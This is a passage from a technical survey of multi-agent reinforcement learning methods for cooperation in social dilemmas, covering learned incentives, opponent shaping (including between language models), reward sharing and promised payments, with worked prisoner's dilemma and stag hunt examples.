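4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to increase its own game reward in the new episode, minus a charge for what it paid in the first.

The fourth step uses the chain rule. If $w$ stands for the settings of the incentive function, $\hat\theta$ for the recipient's policy after its update, and $J$ for the giver's game reward in the new episode, then

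$$\frac{dJ}{dw} = \frac{d\hat\theta}{dw}\cdot\frac{dJ}{d\hat\theta}.$$

The first factor is how the incentive changes what the recipient learns. The second is how the recipient's new behaviour affects the giver.

### A payment above 1

In one round of the standard prisoner's dilemma, let player 1 pay player 2 an amount $g_C$ for cooperating and $g_D$ for defecting. If the players cooperate with probabilities $p$ and $q$, player 2 expects

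$$1 + 2p - q + g_C\,q + g_D\,(1-q).$$

The slope in $q$ is $g_C - g_D - 1$, which is $-1$ without payments, as before. If player 1 pays nothing for defection and more than 1 for cooperation, the slope becomes positive and player 2 learns to cooperate.

Player 1 can learn to make this payment. After an update with step size $\eta$, player 2 cooperates with probability $q + \eta(g_C - g_D - 1)$. Each unit of that probability is worth 2 to player 1, so player 1's game payoff rises by $2\eta$ per unit of $g_C$ and falls by $2\eta$ per unit of $g_D$. Player 1 therefore keeps raising the payment for cooperation and lowering the payment for defection until the difference exceeds 1. If player 2 learns its payments the same way, both learn to cooperate. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents with exact updates converge to mutual cooperation.

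Their proof leaves out player 1's payments. If player 1 counted its expected payment $g_C\,q$ in full, the slope in $g_C$ would be $2\eta - q$. With a step size of 0.01, player 1 would raise the payment only while player 2 cooperated less than 2% of the time. LIO considers only one update ahead, so it compares the full payment with a small change in the recipient's behaviour and does not account for how long that change might last.

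Yang and colleagues also set the cost to zero in their experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so payments, like MATE's tokens, were new reward rather than transfers from the giver. In 20 runs, pairs of LIO agents came close to full mutual cooperation. When one LIO agent played an ordinary policy-gradient learner, the ordinary learner cooperated and the LIO agent defected. In the standard payoff matrix, that gives the LIO agent 3 and its partner 0 before payments. If the LIO agent paid 1.5 out of its own reward, each would have 1.5, which is better for both than mutual defection, but nothing obliges the LIO agent to keep paying.

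Payment rules fixed before play can make cooperation an equilibrium, but a LIO agent may revise its payments after every episode. Once its partner cooperates, the LIO agent gains by paying less, until the partner learns to defect again. Cooperation then depends on how fast the two agents learn.

### Escape Room and Cleanup

Yang and colleagues designed the Escape Room game to test incentives directly. Agents start between a lever and a door. An agent that leaves through the open door earns 10 and ends the episode, but the door opens only while enough others pull the lever. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever or for walking to a closed door. With two players, one must pull and the best possible total is 9; with three, two must pull and the best total is 8. The game gives a puller nothing in return, but the agent that leaves can easily give a puller more than 1 out of its 10.

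Over 20 runs, groups of LIO agents came close to both totals. Independent learners ended with negative totals because they stayed put or went to the closed door. Learners with an added give-reward action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. The same was true of agents that could give rewards and were trained with LOLA, an earlier method that also accounts for the partner's learning. In a one-sided version, where only one agent could leave and only that agent could give rewards, LOLA succeeded in two of 20 runs, while LIO again came close to 9.

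A variant that used a single episode for both updates, instead of a fresh one in the third step, received less reward, varied more in performance and gave larger incentives than necessary.

The Cleanup experiments used two agents on maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 squares, much smaller than the original game's. The agents could see the whole map and could not fine each other. Over five runs, LIO agents collected nearly as many apples as agents trained centrally on their joint reward. One LIO agent specialised in cleaning, while the other collected the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Ordinary learners also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

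Yang and colleagues tested the incentive function on scripted partners to find out what it had learned to reward. At several points in the first 35,000 episodes, the apple collector gave larger rewards to a partner that removed waste than to one that fired its cleaning beam and missed. After 40,000 episodes, it rewarded misses too. Its real partner had stopped missing by then, so training no longer pushed the incentive function to distinguish the two.

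### What the giver has to know

In the main version of LIO, the giver has access to the recipient's policy parameters and can calculate exactly how the recipient will update them. Separately owned agents would rarely have such access to each other, so Yang and colleagues also tested a decentralised version in which each agent estimates the others' policies from their actions. This version solved both Escape Room games, though more slowly.

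Even this version requires the giver to know what the recipient observes and what rewards it gets, and to assume correctly that the recipient learns by policy gradients. Yang and colleagues argue that giving sensible incentives requires most of this information anyway. Their argument is plausible in Escape Room, where everyone's position and costs are visible, but less so when costs are private.

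### Who pays and who loses

LIO penalises the incentive function, not the policy, for the rewards an agent gives to others. Yang and colleagues reason that the policy does not determine these rewards, so penalising it for them would not help it learn. If the penalty is too large, the rewards fall to zero before either agent has learned what they can achieve. If it is too small, agents give wasteful rewards. In Cleanup, the penalty was 0.0001 per unit of reward given.

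*Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reran LIO with its original settings and subtracted payments in full from the giver's return. In Cleanup, the cleaner ended with about +100 and the apple collector with about −60, while ordinary learners earned about 5 each. LIO raised the total from 10 to 40, but the collector paid out more than its apples were worth. Whenever it tried to pay less, its partner stopped cleaning. Such overspending is unsurprising when the cost of payments has little effect on the incentive function.

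In Escape Room, the recipient ended up worse off instead. Chelărescu lowered the reward for leaving to 1.1 but kept the penalty for pulling the lever at 1, so only an incentive between 1 and 1.1 could leave both agents better off than staying put. Ordinary learners stayed put and earned 0. With LIO, one agent learned to leave with the reward, while the other kept pulling the lever after the incentives had stopped and ended with a negative reward.

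Chelărescu calls this exploitation and measures it as how much less an agent earns than it would have among ordinary learners. Yang and colleagues' one-sided Escape Room shows a milder form. The recipient's average return was slightly negative because, once it pulled the lever habitually, the rewards it was given no longer had to offset the full penalty for pulling it.

A recipient can keep such a habit for a long time. A policy-gradient learner that almost always pulls the lever rarely tries anything else, so it gets little evidence that staying put would be better. Meanwhile, the giver's incentive function learns to give smaller rewards, because the recipient keeps helping anyway.

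Chelărescu then let agents reject payments. Exploitation fell, but so did cooperation, and neither agent could get the other to pull the lever. Rejecting payments also does little to protect an agent whose partner has stopped paying. The recipient would need some assurance about future payments, or would have to unlearn its habit as quickly as the payments fell.

### LOLA: influence through one's own moves

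LIO belongs to a wider family of methods called opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what others learn. The family began in 2018 with Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, by Jakob Foerster and colleagues. LOLA involves no payments. An ordinary learner improves its payoff $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ against the partner's present policy, $\theta_2$. A LOLA agent improves

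$$V_1(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2),$$

where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the update it expects the partner to make. Since this update depends on $\theta_1$, the agent can steer it.

In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, the LOLA agent defects because nothing it does changes its partner's update.

Repetition gives a LOLA agent some influence over its partner, because a partner with a reactive strategy learns to cooperate more when the agent's reciprocity is above 1/2. The agent can therefore encourage cooperation by returning it and punishing defection. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the researchers were surprised when LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which nobody had programmed into them. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, LIO did about as well as LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their results differed in Escape Room, where an agent's own moves give it less influence over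 its partner.

LOLA shares some of LIO's weaknesses. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) points out that LOLA has to know the opponent's learning rule, relies on noisy estimates of second derivatives and considers only the next update. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS, 2022) avoids these limitations by treating many episodes as one long game. The opponent updates between episodes, and the shaper learns from its own total reward over all of them. The shaper can then discover by trial and error which behaviour changes the opponent to the shaper's advantage.

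### Extortion, and what happens when two shapers meet

A player that shapes an ordinary learner usually earns the most by cooperating with it only partially. Suppose a player cooperates after 60% of its partner's cooperative moves and never after a defection. Its reciprocity is 0.6, so the partner still gains by cooperating more and eventually cooperates every time. In the standard matrix, the partner then earns 1.2 per round and the player earns 2.4. Game theorists call such a strategy extortion. The partner does slightly better than under mutual defection, but most of the gain goes to the extorter.

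If two such players meet, they begin with mutual defection, because neither cooperates after a defection. But each has a reciprocity above 1/2, so each can gain by becoming more forgiving. With reactive strategies and equal learning rates, they stop becoming more forgiving when both players' reciprocity has fallen to 1/2. By then they cooperate in just under a quarter of rounds. Mutual extortion can therefore move learners away from defection, but in this simple model it doesn't lead to full cooperation.

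More sophisticated agents can do better. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models that choose each move in a 100-round game based on the full history so far. Such a model can adapt to its opponent during a game without changing its weights. Other agents can shape this fast learning, while slower updates to the model's weights can teach it to shape the learning of others.

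Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told which was which. With two different training algorithms, agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Weis and colleagues then reproduced the suspected mechanism in stages:

- An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent and play a good reply within a game.
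- They froze this agent, and a new agent trained against it learned to extort it.
- Two extorting agents then trained against each other, and both became more cooperative.

Two control experiments ended in mutual defection. In one, agents trained only against each other. In the other, they trained against the full mix of opponents but were told at the start of each game who their opponent was. In both cases, agents no longer had to work out an opponent's strategy during play, so they didn't develop the adaptability that makes shaping possible. This method doesn't require any agent to pay or make a commitment, but someone has to supply the varied training partners.

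Shapers of different designs often fail to cooperate with each other. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament of eight shaping methods in which mutual cooperation gave a payoff of 3 per round. The players' average payoff exceeded 2.2 in only two of the 28 pairings between different methods. M-FOS and its successor, SHAPER, scored 1.42 and 1.35 against each other, although each scored over 3.5 against an ordinary learner.

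Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, learns the rule an agent uses to update its policy. By the end of 50 matches, an ordinary learner cooperated with DUOS in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues froze DUOS's policy after the first match, the ordinary learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. DUOS therefore induced the learner to cooperate by changing its own behaviour over time.

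DUOS cooperated with a copy of itself in 99.8% of the final rounds. This is weaker evidence for cooperation between selfish shapers than it seems. Training included many games between copies, in which Lee and colleagues rewarded each copy with the average of their two payoffs. An agent rewarded this way has a direct reason to cooperate with its copy.

### Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment gets a similar effect to LOLA's without simulating the partner's update. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, assume that the partner tends to choose actions that have a higher expected return for it. An agent can then influence the partner by changing what those actions are worth. From this they derive a small change to the ordinary policy-gradient update, which replaces the agent's advantage $A^1_t$ at step $t$ with

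$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t.$$

Here $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has recently done. The update favours actions that help the partner if the agent has done well, and actions that hurt the partner if it has done badly.

For a rough example, consider only the current round's payoffs in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating costs the agent 1 and brings the partner 2. If $S$ is the sum in brackets, the modified advantage of cooperating over defecting is

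$$-1 + 2\beta\gamma S.$$

The agent becomes more cooperative when $\beta\gamma S$ is above 1/2, and less cooperative after bad experiences. Duque and colleagues trained agents on the repeated game, and the agents learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

In a single round there are no earlier steps, so the sum is zero and the agent defects. Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, so Advantage Alignment creates no new equilibrium. It makes learners more likely to reach one of the cooperative equilibria that already exist in the repeated game, but it does not move agents away from permanent defection once they have settled on it.

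Duque and colleagues also tested Advantage Alignment in a negotiation game, where two agents bid for items that are worth 5 to one and 1 to the other. Ordinary PPO agents bid high for everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards did well with each other but did worse than ordinary PPO agents when playing against them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and stopped cooperating when the other agent always bid high.

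In a seven-player version of Harvest, five copies of an agent trained with Advantage Alignment played with two agents that overharvested. The Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a strong selfish baseline scores 1. No other method scored above 0.94. The 1.63 came from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may have done worse.

Duque and colleagues later tested Advantage Alignment in InvestESG, the climate investment simulation, using the version with a clear social dilemma. The method produced more total wealth than PPO, even when the PPO investors got an extra reward for backing companies with good climate records. Companies also spent less on mitigation under Advantage Alignment because they timed that spending better.

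The prisoner's dilemma result is in doubt. Lee and colleagues, who found no released code, rebuilt the experiment, and none of their six training runs reproduced the published behaviour. The original paper does not state its exact payoffs, so the failure may be due to their reconstruction.

### Shaping language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether one language model can shape another's learning. They had two copies of Gemma 2, a small model, play repeated two-player games. One copy, the ordinary learner, received the last pair of moves and updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, also received a running count of past outcomes, and it updated its weights only after five episodes, based on its total reward. It could therefore learn how its moves in one episode affected its opponent in the next.

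| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper rewarded for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated at first, then cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while and slowly reduced it further. Its opponent kept cooperating almost all the time. This is harsher than the extortion described above, which leaves the victim better off than mutual defection. It is also not an equilibrium, since the opponent could have secured at least 1 per round by always defecting, which it failed to learn.

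In the stag hunt, the same selfish method helped both players. About 90% of pairs without a shaper settled on the safe choice, whereas pairs with one consistently hunted together. The shaper had nothing to gain by exploiting its partner, because joint hunting was the best outcome for both.

Shaping led to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only after Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward. When they instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both agents' payoffs, the shaper cooperated and its opponent defected at equilibrium. All these results come from one small model that answered with a single word or letter, and larger models that can reason or negotiate may be harder to shape.

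In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) sought to train language models that cooperate without being easy to exploit. They first trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning in three repeated games. All the models became greedy, although they had started with cooperative habits. This happened even in a game where players could exchange messages about how much they valued some coins before dividing them, although talk helps language models that are no longer learning.

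The greedy models could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that had not trained on these games and that cooperated too readily when it used little reasoning.

Models that Piche and colleagues trained with Advantage Alignment earned more together and stopped cooperating with greedy opponents. When the researchers froze one of these models and trained a selfish learner against it, the learner did not find a way to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. The finished model needs no information about its opponent's rewards, but training requires this information because the update uses the other agent's advantage. A developer can supply it when training a model against copies of itself. Rival companies whose agents learn from each other after deployment would have to disclose their agents' rewards or estimate each other's.

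## Sharing rewards: how large a stake in the other agent is enough

Unlike shaping another agent's learning, reward sharing requires no knowledge of how that agent learns. Before play, each agent commits to giving the others a fixed fraction of its reward and receives a fraction of theirs in return. The agents then learn independently as before, each from its reward after sharing. Sharing only redistributes reward, so any given set of moves yields the same welfare as before.

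### The threshold in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose both players in one round of the standard prisoner's dilemma keep a share $s$ of their payoff and give away the rest. If they cooperate with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the first player now expects

$$s(1+2q-p) + (1-s)(1+2p-q) = 1 + (2-3s)\,p + (3s-1)\,q.$$

The slope in $p$ was $-1$ without sharing and is now $2-3s$. Cooperating still lowers the player's own payoff by 1, but the player bears only $s$ of that loss and receives $1-s$ of the 2 that the partner gains. Cooperation is therefore at least as good as defection against any partner if $s$ is at most 2/3. With $s = 0.6$, the payoffs are:

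| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.2, 1.8 |
| **Defect** | 1.8, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, so learners cannot get stuck there. Once both players cooperate, sharing also leaves their rewards unchanged, because each gives 0.8 and receives 0.8.

In Wang and colleagues' stag hunt, sharing cannot make hunting dominant. A forager earns 1 whatever its partner does, so a lone hunter creates no benefit to share. But a forager now bears part of its partner's loss from hunting alone. Hunting becomes worthwhile when the partner hunts with probability above

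$$s \times \frac{1-r}{2-r},$$

which is the old threshold multiplied by $s$. At medium risk, an equal split lowers it from 7/8 to 7/16. Sharing thus creates a better equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, while in this stag hunt it makes an existing one easier to reach.

### More players

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer*, turn this threshold into a measure of how hard a dilemma is. Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ and splits the rest equally among the others. An agent whose game reward is $r_i$ ends up with

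$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

The self-interest level, $s^*$, is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation is still a best reply to anything the others do. With $n$ agents, it is at least $1/n$ in social dilemmas as defined here, where each act of cooperation raises welfare. This is because at $s = 1/n$ every agent receives the average reward, so it gains whenever welfare rises.

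If cooperating costs an agent $d$ and gives the others $c$ in total, spread evenly, the level is

$$s^* = \frac{c}{c + d(n-1)}.$$

The standard matrix has $c = 2$ and $d = 1$. Willis and colleagues use $c = 3$ in their example, which raises the two-player threshold to 3/4. Their versions of chicken and the stag hunt both have a threshold of 2/3.

| Players | Share kept, $c = 2$ | Share kept, $c = 3$ | Share kept under an equal split |
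|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 33% |
| 5 | 33% | 43% | 20% |
| 10 | 18% | 25% | 10% |

The required sacrifice grows quickly with the size of the group, but at the threshold an agent must value a unit of reward to any other agent $d/c$ as much as a unit to itself, regardless of group size. In the standard matrix $d/c$ is 1/2, which is also the level of reciprocity that makes a gradient learner more cooperative in the repeated game.

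Agents can keep more of their rewards if they direct their shares to the players whose cooperation they depend on. Suppose the players stand in a circle and each one's cooperation benefits only one neighbour. With $c = 3$, each needs to give 25% to the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it, however large the circle. When everyone affects everyone equally, targeting does not let them keep more. Willis and colleagues find the best pattern of shares with a linear program, but the number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of players. Their solver took 0.02 seconds for eight players and 86 seconds for seventeen.

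### Estimating the threshold by training

In a grid world, agents can cooperate to varying degrees, and nobody can write down the payoff matrix. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated the threshold from what agents learn. They trained PPO agents with separate networks, starting with one and adding more until there were seven. In Harvest, groups of up to four did well without sharing rewards, but larger groups stripped the patches bare.

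The researchers then lowered $s$ in steps, training for 9,000 episodes at each value. The threshold was the largest $s$ at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best total they measured. The averages below come from five runs.

| Share kept | Total reward in Harvest | Total reward in Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 295 | 3,646 |
| 29% | 540 | 4,173 |
| 25% | 510 | 4,613 |
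| 22% | 524 | 4,289 |

This puts the threshold between 29% and 33% in Harvest and between 25% and 29% in Clean Up. Agents had to give away roughly 70% to 75% of their rewards, but they still kept more than the 14% each would have had under a fully common reward. In one Clean Up run, an agent came to clean full-time and pick no apples, and its only reward was its share of what the other agents earned.

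This test is demanding because the agents start with selfish habits. Agents that had only played alone also learned to cooperate when they kept slightly more of their own reward than the threshold, although more slowly. The estimate also depends on the learning algorithm. Even with sharing, seven agents in Harvest together collected less than a single agent had collected alone. They would all have been better off if one agent had harvested alone and shared its harvest with the other six.

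Willis and colleagues also mixed trained cooperators with trained defectors. In their version of Harvest, an agent did better by defecting than by cooperating, however many others cooperated. That makes it a prisoner's dilemma, unlike the open version from Guo and colleagues, where cooperating was better when others cooperated. Sharing rewards therefore seems to have changed the incentives here, rather than only helping agents find an existing equilibrium.

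A third environment, Externality Mushrooms, was not a dilemma by the paper's definition. Sharing rewards did not raise their total, and welfare was highest with one defector in the group. Selfish agents would have gained from eating the mushrooms that reward everyone, because eating one kind of mushroom makes more of that kind grow. Agents trained with PPO did not learn to exploit this delayed benefit unless the researchers added players gradually. Low returns among selfish learners can therefore reflect a learning problem that changing the incentives will not fix.

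### Why a selfish agent would agree

Suppose each player in the standard prisoner's dilemma decides alone whether to commit 40% of its payoff to the other. If both commit, they cooperate and earn 2 each. If only one commits, both still defect, because 40% is too little to make the recipient cooperate and the giver has no share of its partner's payoff. The giver then earns 0.6 and the recipient 1.4. If neither commits, both earn 1. The decision to share is therefore a stag hunt, in which committing has the higher expected payoff only if the partner commits with probability above 40%.

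A larger share removes the risk. If only one player commits 55%, the recipient gets back 1.10 for each unit it gives up by cooperating, so it cooperates. The giver defects and ends up with 1.35, while the recipient ends up with 1.65, both more than 1. If both commit 55%, each earns 2. Committing is therefore the better choice whatever the other player does.

But if players can also choose the size of the share, each has a reason to offer less. If one player commits to sharing 55%, a 23% share from the other is enough to keep both cooperating. The player offering 23% then earns 2.64, and its partner earns 1.36.

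Agreements to share rewards must be enforced, and Willis and colleagues suggest using legal contracts or code that executes automatically. If the deal took effect only once everyone had accepted it, no agent would risk committing alone. A fixed share is also simpler to write down than payments tied to particular actions, which need terms for every situation.

Willis and colleagues acknowledge that signing a reward-sharing agreement is not always rational. In their game of chicken, a player who expects the other to yield can earn 4 by defecting, but only 3 under the agreement. A player whose rewards are three times as large as the other's may also object, because the shares that make cooperation dominant can leave both with equal amounts.

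### Trading shares

Agents might also find suitable shares by trial and error. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 3 subtracted from every payoff in the standard matrix, so the pair's total is −2 per round if both cooperate and −4 if both defect.

| Rule for sharing | Total per round after training |
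|---|---|
| No sharing | −4 |
| Rewards always split equally | −2 |
| Split only in rounds where both choose to share | −4 |
| Agents trade shares in blocks of 50% | −2 |
| Agents trade shares in blocks of 10% | −2 |

Having the option to share each round did not help, because an agent could defect and refuse to share at the same time. In the trading versions, each agent starts with all of its own shares, and the environment makes or reverses a swap only if both agents agree. This commitment probably explains the difference, since an agent that has traded away half its reward cannot take it back alone just before defecting.

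The agents learned slowly, and those that traded in blocks of 50% drifted towards mutual defection before they recovered. With blocks of 10%, cooperation seemed to hold when each agent kept about 40% of its own shares, well below the theoretical maximum of two-thirds. Agents always traded shares one for one, which suits identical players. Kölle and colleagues leave open how a market should price shares when players differ, and whether agents can always find a stable allocation.

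They also had two agents choose their shares before each episode of a small Cleanup game. If the agents disagreed, each kept the larger proposed share of its own reward. One agent learned to clean while the other picked apples, and their total rose to about 11, though it was unclear whether the total would stay there.

### Learning how much to share

Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, let agents adjust their shares continually during training. They begin with a limit on what any such scheme can achieve, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem of 1983. As they state it, no mechanism can satisfy four conditions at once:

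- Behaviour maximises welfare.
- Payments balance, with no outside money and none destroyed.
- Every agent wants to take part.
- The resulting behaviour is a Nash equilibrium.

The original theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who each privately know what a good is worth to them, so it does not rule out a solution when everyone knows the payoffs. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, an enforced 40% exchange that needs both players' consent meets all four conditions. The difficulty arises when agents can gain by misstating their costs or benefits, for example to get a larger share from others.

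D3C guarantees only that payments balance and tries to approximate the rest. Each agent starts with 99% of its weight on its own reward and spreads the remainder over the others. Ideally, the agents would choose shares that minimise the price of anarchy, but computing it is intractable in most games. So Gemp and colleagues derive an upper bound on it that covers only the strategies along the group's next learning step. To lower this bound, an agent keeps its current shares while its results improve and changes them when its results get worse. In the grid worlds, agents cannot calculate which change would help, so each tries a random change for several training steps and moves the opposite way if its return falls.

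They first tested D3C on four drivers with two routes. Each route has one road that always takes 45 minutes and one that takes 10 minutes per car. If the drivers split evenly, each arrives in 65 minutes. If a shortcut that takes no time connects the two congested roads, every driver prefers to use it, and when all four do, the journey takes 80 minutes. Selfish learners ended up with the 80-minute journey, while D3C agents came close to the lowest possible total travel time.

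Across 1,000 runs of a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, D3C brought the price of anarchy down from 10/9 to about 1. The initial loss was small, but the method also worked in a version where the price of anarchy started at 10. In Coins, agents came close to fully cooperative returns, though they sometimes lapsed into defection before recovering. In five-player Cleanup, D3C agents did better than selfish learners both individually and in total. They also took turns cleaning, whereas agents trained directly on welfare always left the cleaning to the same two agents.

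In the longer version of *D3C* (2020), Gemp and colleagues also tried a more selfish rule, under which each agent set its shares to improve its own original payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, this worked for two players but failed for three, five and ten. The standard rule uses the agent's reward after sharing, so agents have to accept this mixed reward as their goal while they learn. They also cannot opt out, because other agents can pass part of their losses to them without their consent.

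Agents that join end up better off than selfish holdouts in this prisoner's dilemma. But players in this game choose separately how to treat each opponent, so members can cooperate with each other and defect against holdouts. In Cleanup, members can't keep the benefits of cooperation from holdouts, because clean water makes apples grow for everyone.

The longer version also casts doubt on small Cleanup games as a test. Ordinary selfish learners reached the maximum in a game modelled on the one where Yang and colleagues' selfish learners had failed. Success on such maps, including the share traders', is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism works.

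### Building in concern for others

A designer can get a similar objective without moving any reward, by making an agent value what its partner earns. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave an agent the utility

$$(1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j,$$

where $R_i$ is its own reward and $R_j$ its partner's. This has the same form as reward sharing with $s = 1-\alpha$, but the partner receives nothing. Concern for others changes the behaviour of the agent that has it, while a share given away changes the behaviour of the agent that receives it.

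In the stag hunt, it can be enough for one agent to be concerned for the other's reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows as either player becomes more concerned. When they trained pairs of agents on the one-round game, one agent with $\alpha = 1/2$ helped almost as much as two. Because joint hunting is best for both, an owner can gain by giving its agent such preferences. In grid worlds, one concerned agent could help when the task was to wait for plants to ripen, but made little difference when a stag chased whichever agent was nearest. The effect also weakened in larger groups. Among five agents, one concerned agent could make a large difference at the centre of a star-shaped network, but not in a fully connected group.

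In the standard prisoner's dilemma, an agent with $\alpha = 1/2$ cooperates and a selfish partner defects, so the agent earns 0 and its partner earns 3. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn of this kind of exploitation. Built-in concern for the other agent therefore works best when one developer controls all the agents. Separate owners would each want the others' agents to have it.

The risk is smaller in some repeated settings. In a model of electricity consumers, *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) reports that both sides have lower costs when only one uses cooperative reward terms than when neither does. The side without these terms gains more when the game is less likely to continue.

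Agents that weigh others' rewards usually also need to observe those rewards. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) have each agent instead learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it sees others do. In Escape Room and Clean Up, the best of these agents matched agents that saw the true rewards. In Harvest, they did better than selfish learners but produced less than agents that saw the true rewards. The estimates are most reliable when all agents value the same things, and someone still has to make the agents care about others' rewards.

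## Payments promised in advance by each player

A player can promise to pay the other player a particular sum for a particular outcome, such as the other player cooperating, whereas an agent that shares its reward gives up the same fraction whatever happens. Unlike an unconditional gift, a promise to pay for cooperation gives the other player a reason to cooperate.

In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) asked whether selfish players would choose to make such promises. In their model, each player owns a no-regret agent, much as an advertiser uses software to bid for ad space. Each player first chooses a payment rule, which sets how much their agent pays each of the others after every possible outcome of a round, up to a fixed cap. The agents then play many rounds, each learning from its payoff in the game plus the payments it receives and minus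 those it makes. The players know all the payoffs, keep their rules fixed while the agents learn, and care only about their own long-run average payoff.

### One player pays

Suppose player 1 in the standard prisoner's dilemma promises 1.1 whenever player 2 cooperates, and player 2 promises nothing. The payoffs become:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 0.9, 3.1 | 0, 3 |
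| **Player 1 defects** | 1.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

As in the LIO example, a payment above 1 is enough for player 2's agent to learn to cooperate, while player 1's agent still earns 1 more by defecting. The players end up with 1.9 and 1.1, up from 1 each. If the promise is only slightly above 1, they get just under 2 and just over 1, for a total of 3 out of a possible 4.

Not paying is therefore unstable, because if neither player pays, either can nearly double its payoff by starting to pay. The payer also keeps almost all of the gain. It would gain nothing by paying for mutual cooperation instead, because its own agent would then have to cooperate too. It would receive 2 and pay 1, which leaves it no better off than mutual defection.

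Player 2 may do better than accepting the money by promising slightly more than 1 for player 1's cooperation, so that both agents cooperate. Kolumbus and colleagues show that player 1 can block this by also promising to pay player 2 the maximum amount whenever player 1's own agent cooperates. Cooperating then costs player 1's agent so much that player 2 cannot profitably pay it to cooperate. The standard matrix is a borderline case for this strategy, because player 1 ends up with slightly less than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

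In Kolumbus and colleagues' example, the strategy gives an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. Mutual defection gives each player 1/3. A lone defector gets 2 if it is player 1 but only 1 if it is player 2, and the lone cooperator gets nothing. If player 1 pays player 2 slightly more than 1/3 to cooperate, player 1 ends up with about 5/3 and player 2 with about 1/3. In a second equilibrium, player 2 pays instead, and player 1 gets about 1/3 and player 2 about 2/3. Neither player does worse than under mutual defection in either equilibrium, but their combined payoff is 2 in the first and 1 in the second.

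### When a player gains by paying

Kolumbus and colleagues derive a general condition for when paying is worthwhile. Suppose that without payments the agents settle on outcome $x$, and player $i$ wants them to settle on $y$. Player $i$ gains by paying for this change if

$$w(y) - w(x) \;>\; \sum_{j \ne i}\left[u_j^{BR}(y) - u_j(x)\right].$$

Here $w$ is welfare, $u_j(x)$ is what player $j$ earns at $x$, and $u_j^{BR}(y)$ is the most that $j$ could earn if everyone else played their part in $y$. The payer must leave every other player with at least that much, or their agents would play something else. The payer keeps the rest of the increase in welfare as profit.

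In the standard prisoner's dilemma, getting only player 2 to cooperate raises welfare from 2 to 3. Player 2 can earn at most 1 against a defector, which it already earns, so player 1 keeps the whole gain of 1. Mutual cooperation would raise welfare by 2, but player 2 could earn 3 against a cooperator, 2 more than it earns now, so none of the gain would be left for player 1.

If $y$ is already an equilibrium, the payments needed to induce it fall to almost nothing in the long run. In Wang and colleagues' medium-risk stag hunt, a player who hunts alone gets −6 instead of the 1 it could get by foraging. Player 1 can promise to pay player 2 slightly more than 7 whenever player 2 hunts alone. Hunting is then better for player 2 whatever player 1 does, and once player 2 hunts reliably, player 1 does best to hunt as well. Player 1 may have to pay a few times while the agents are learning, but afterwards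 both hunt and it owes nothing. Any pair of no-regret agents ends up hunting together this way, whereas most pairs with unconditional gifts did not.

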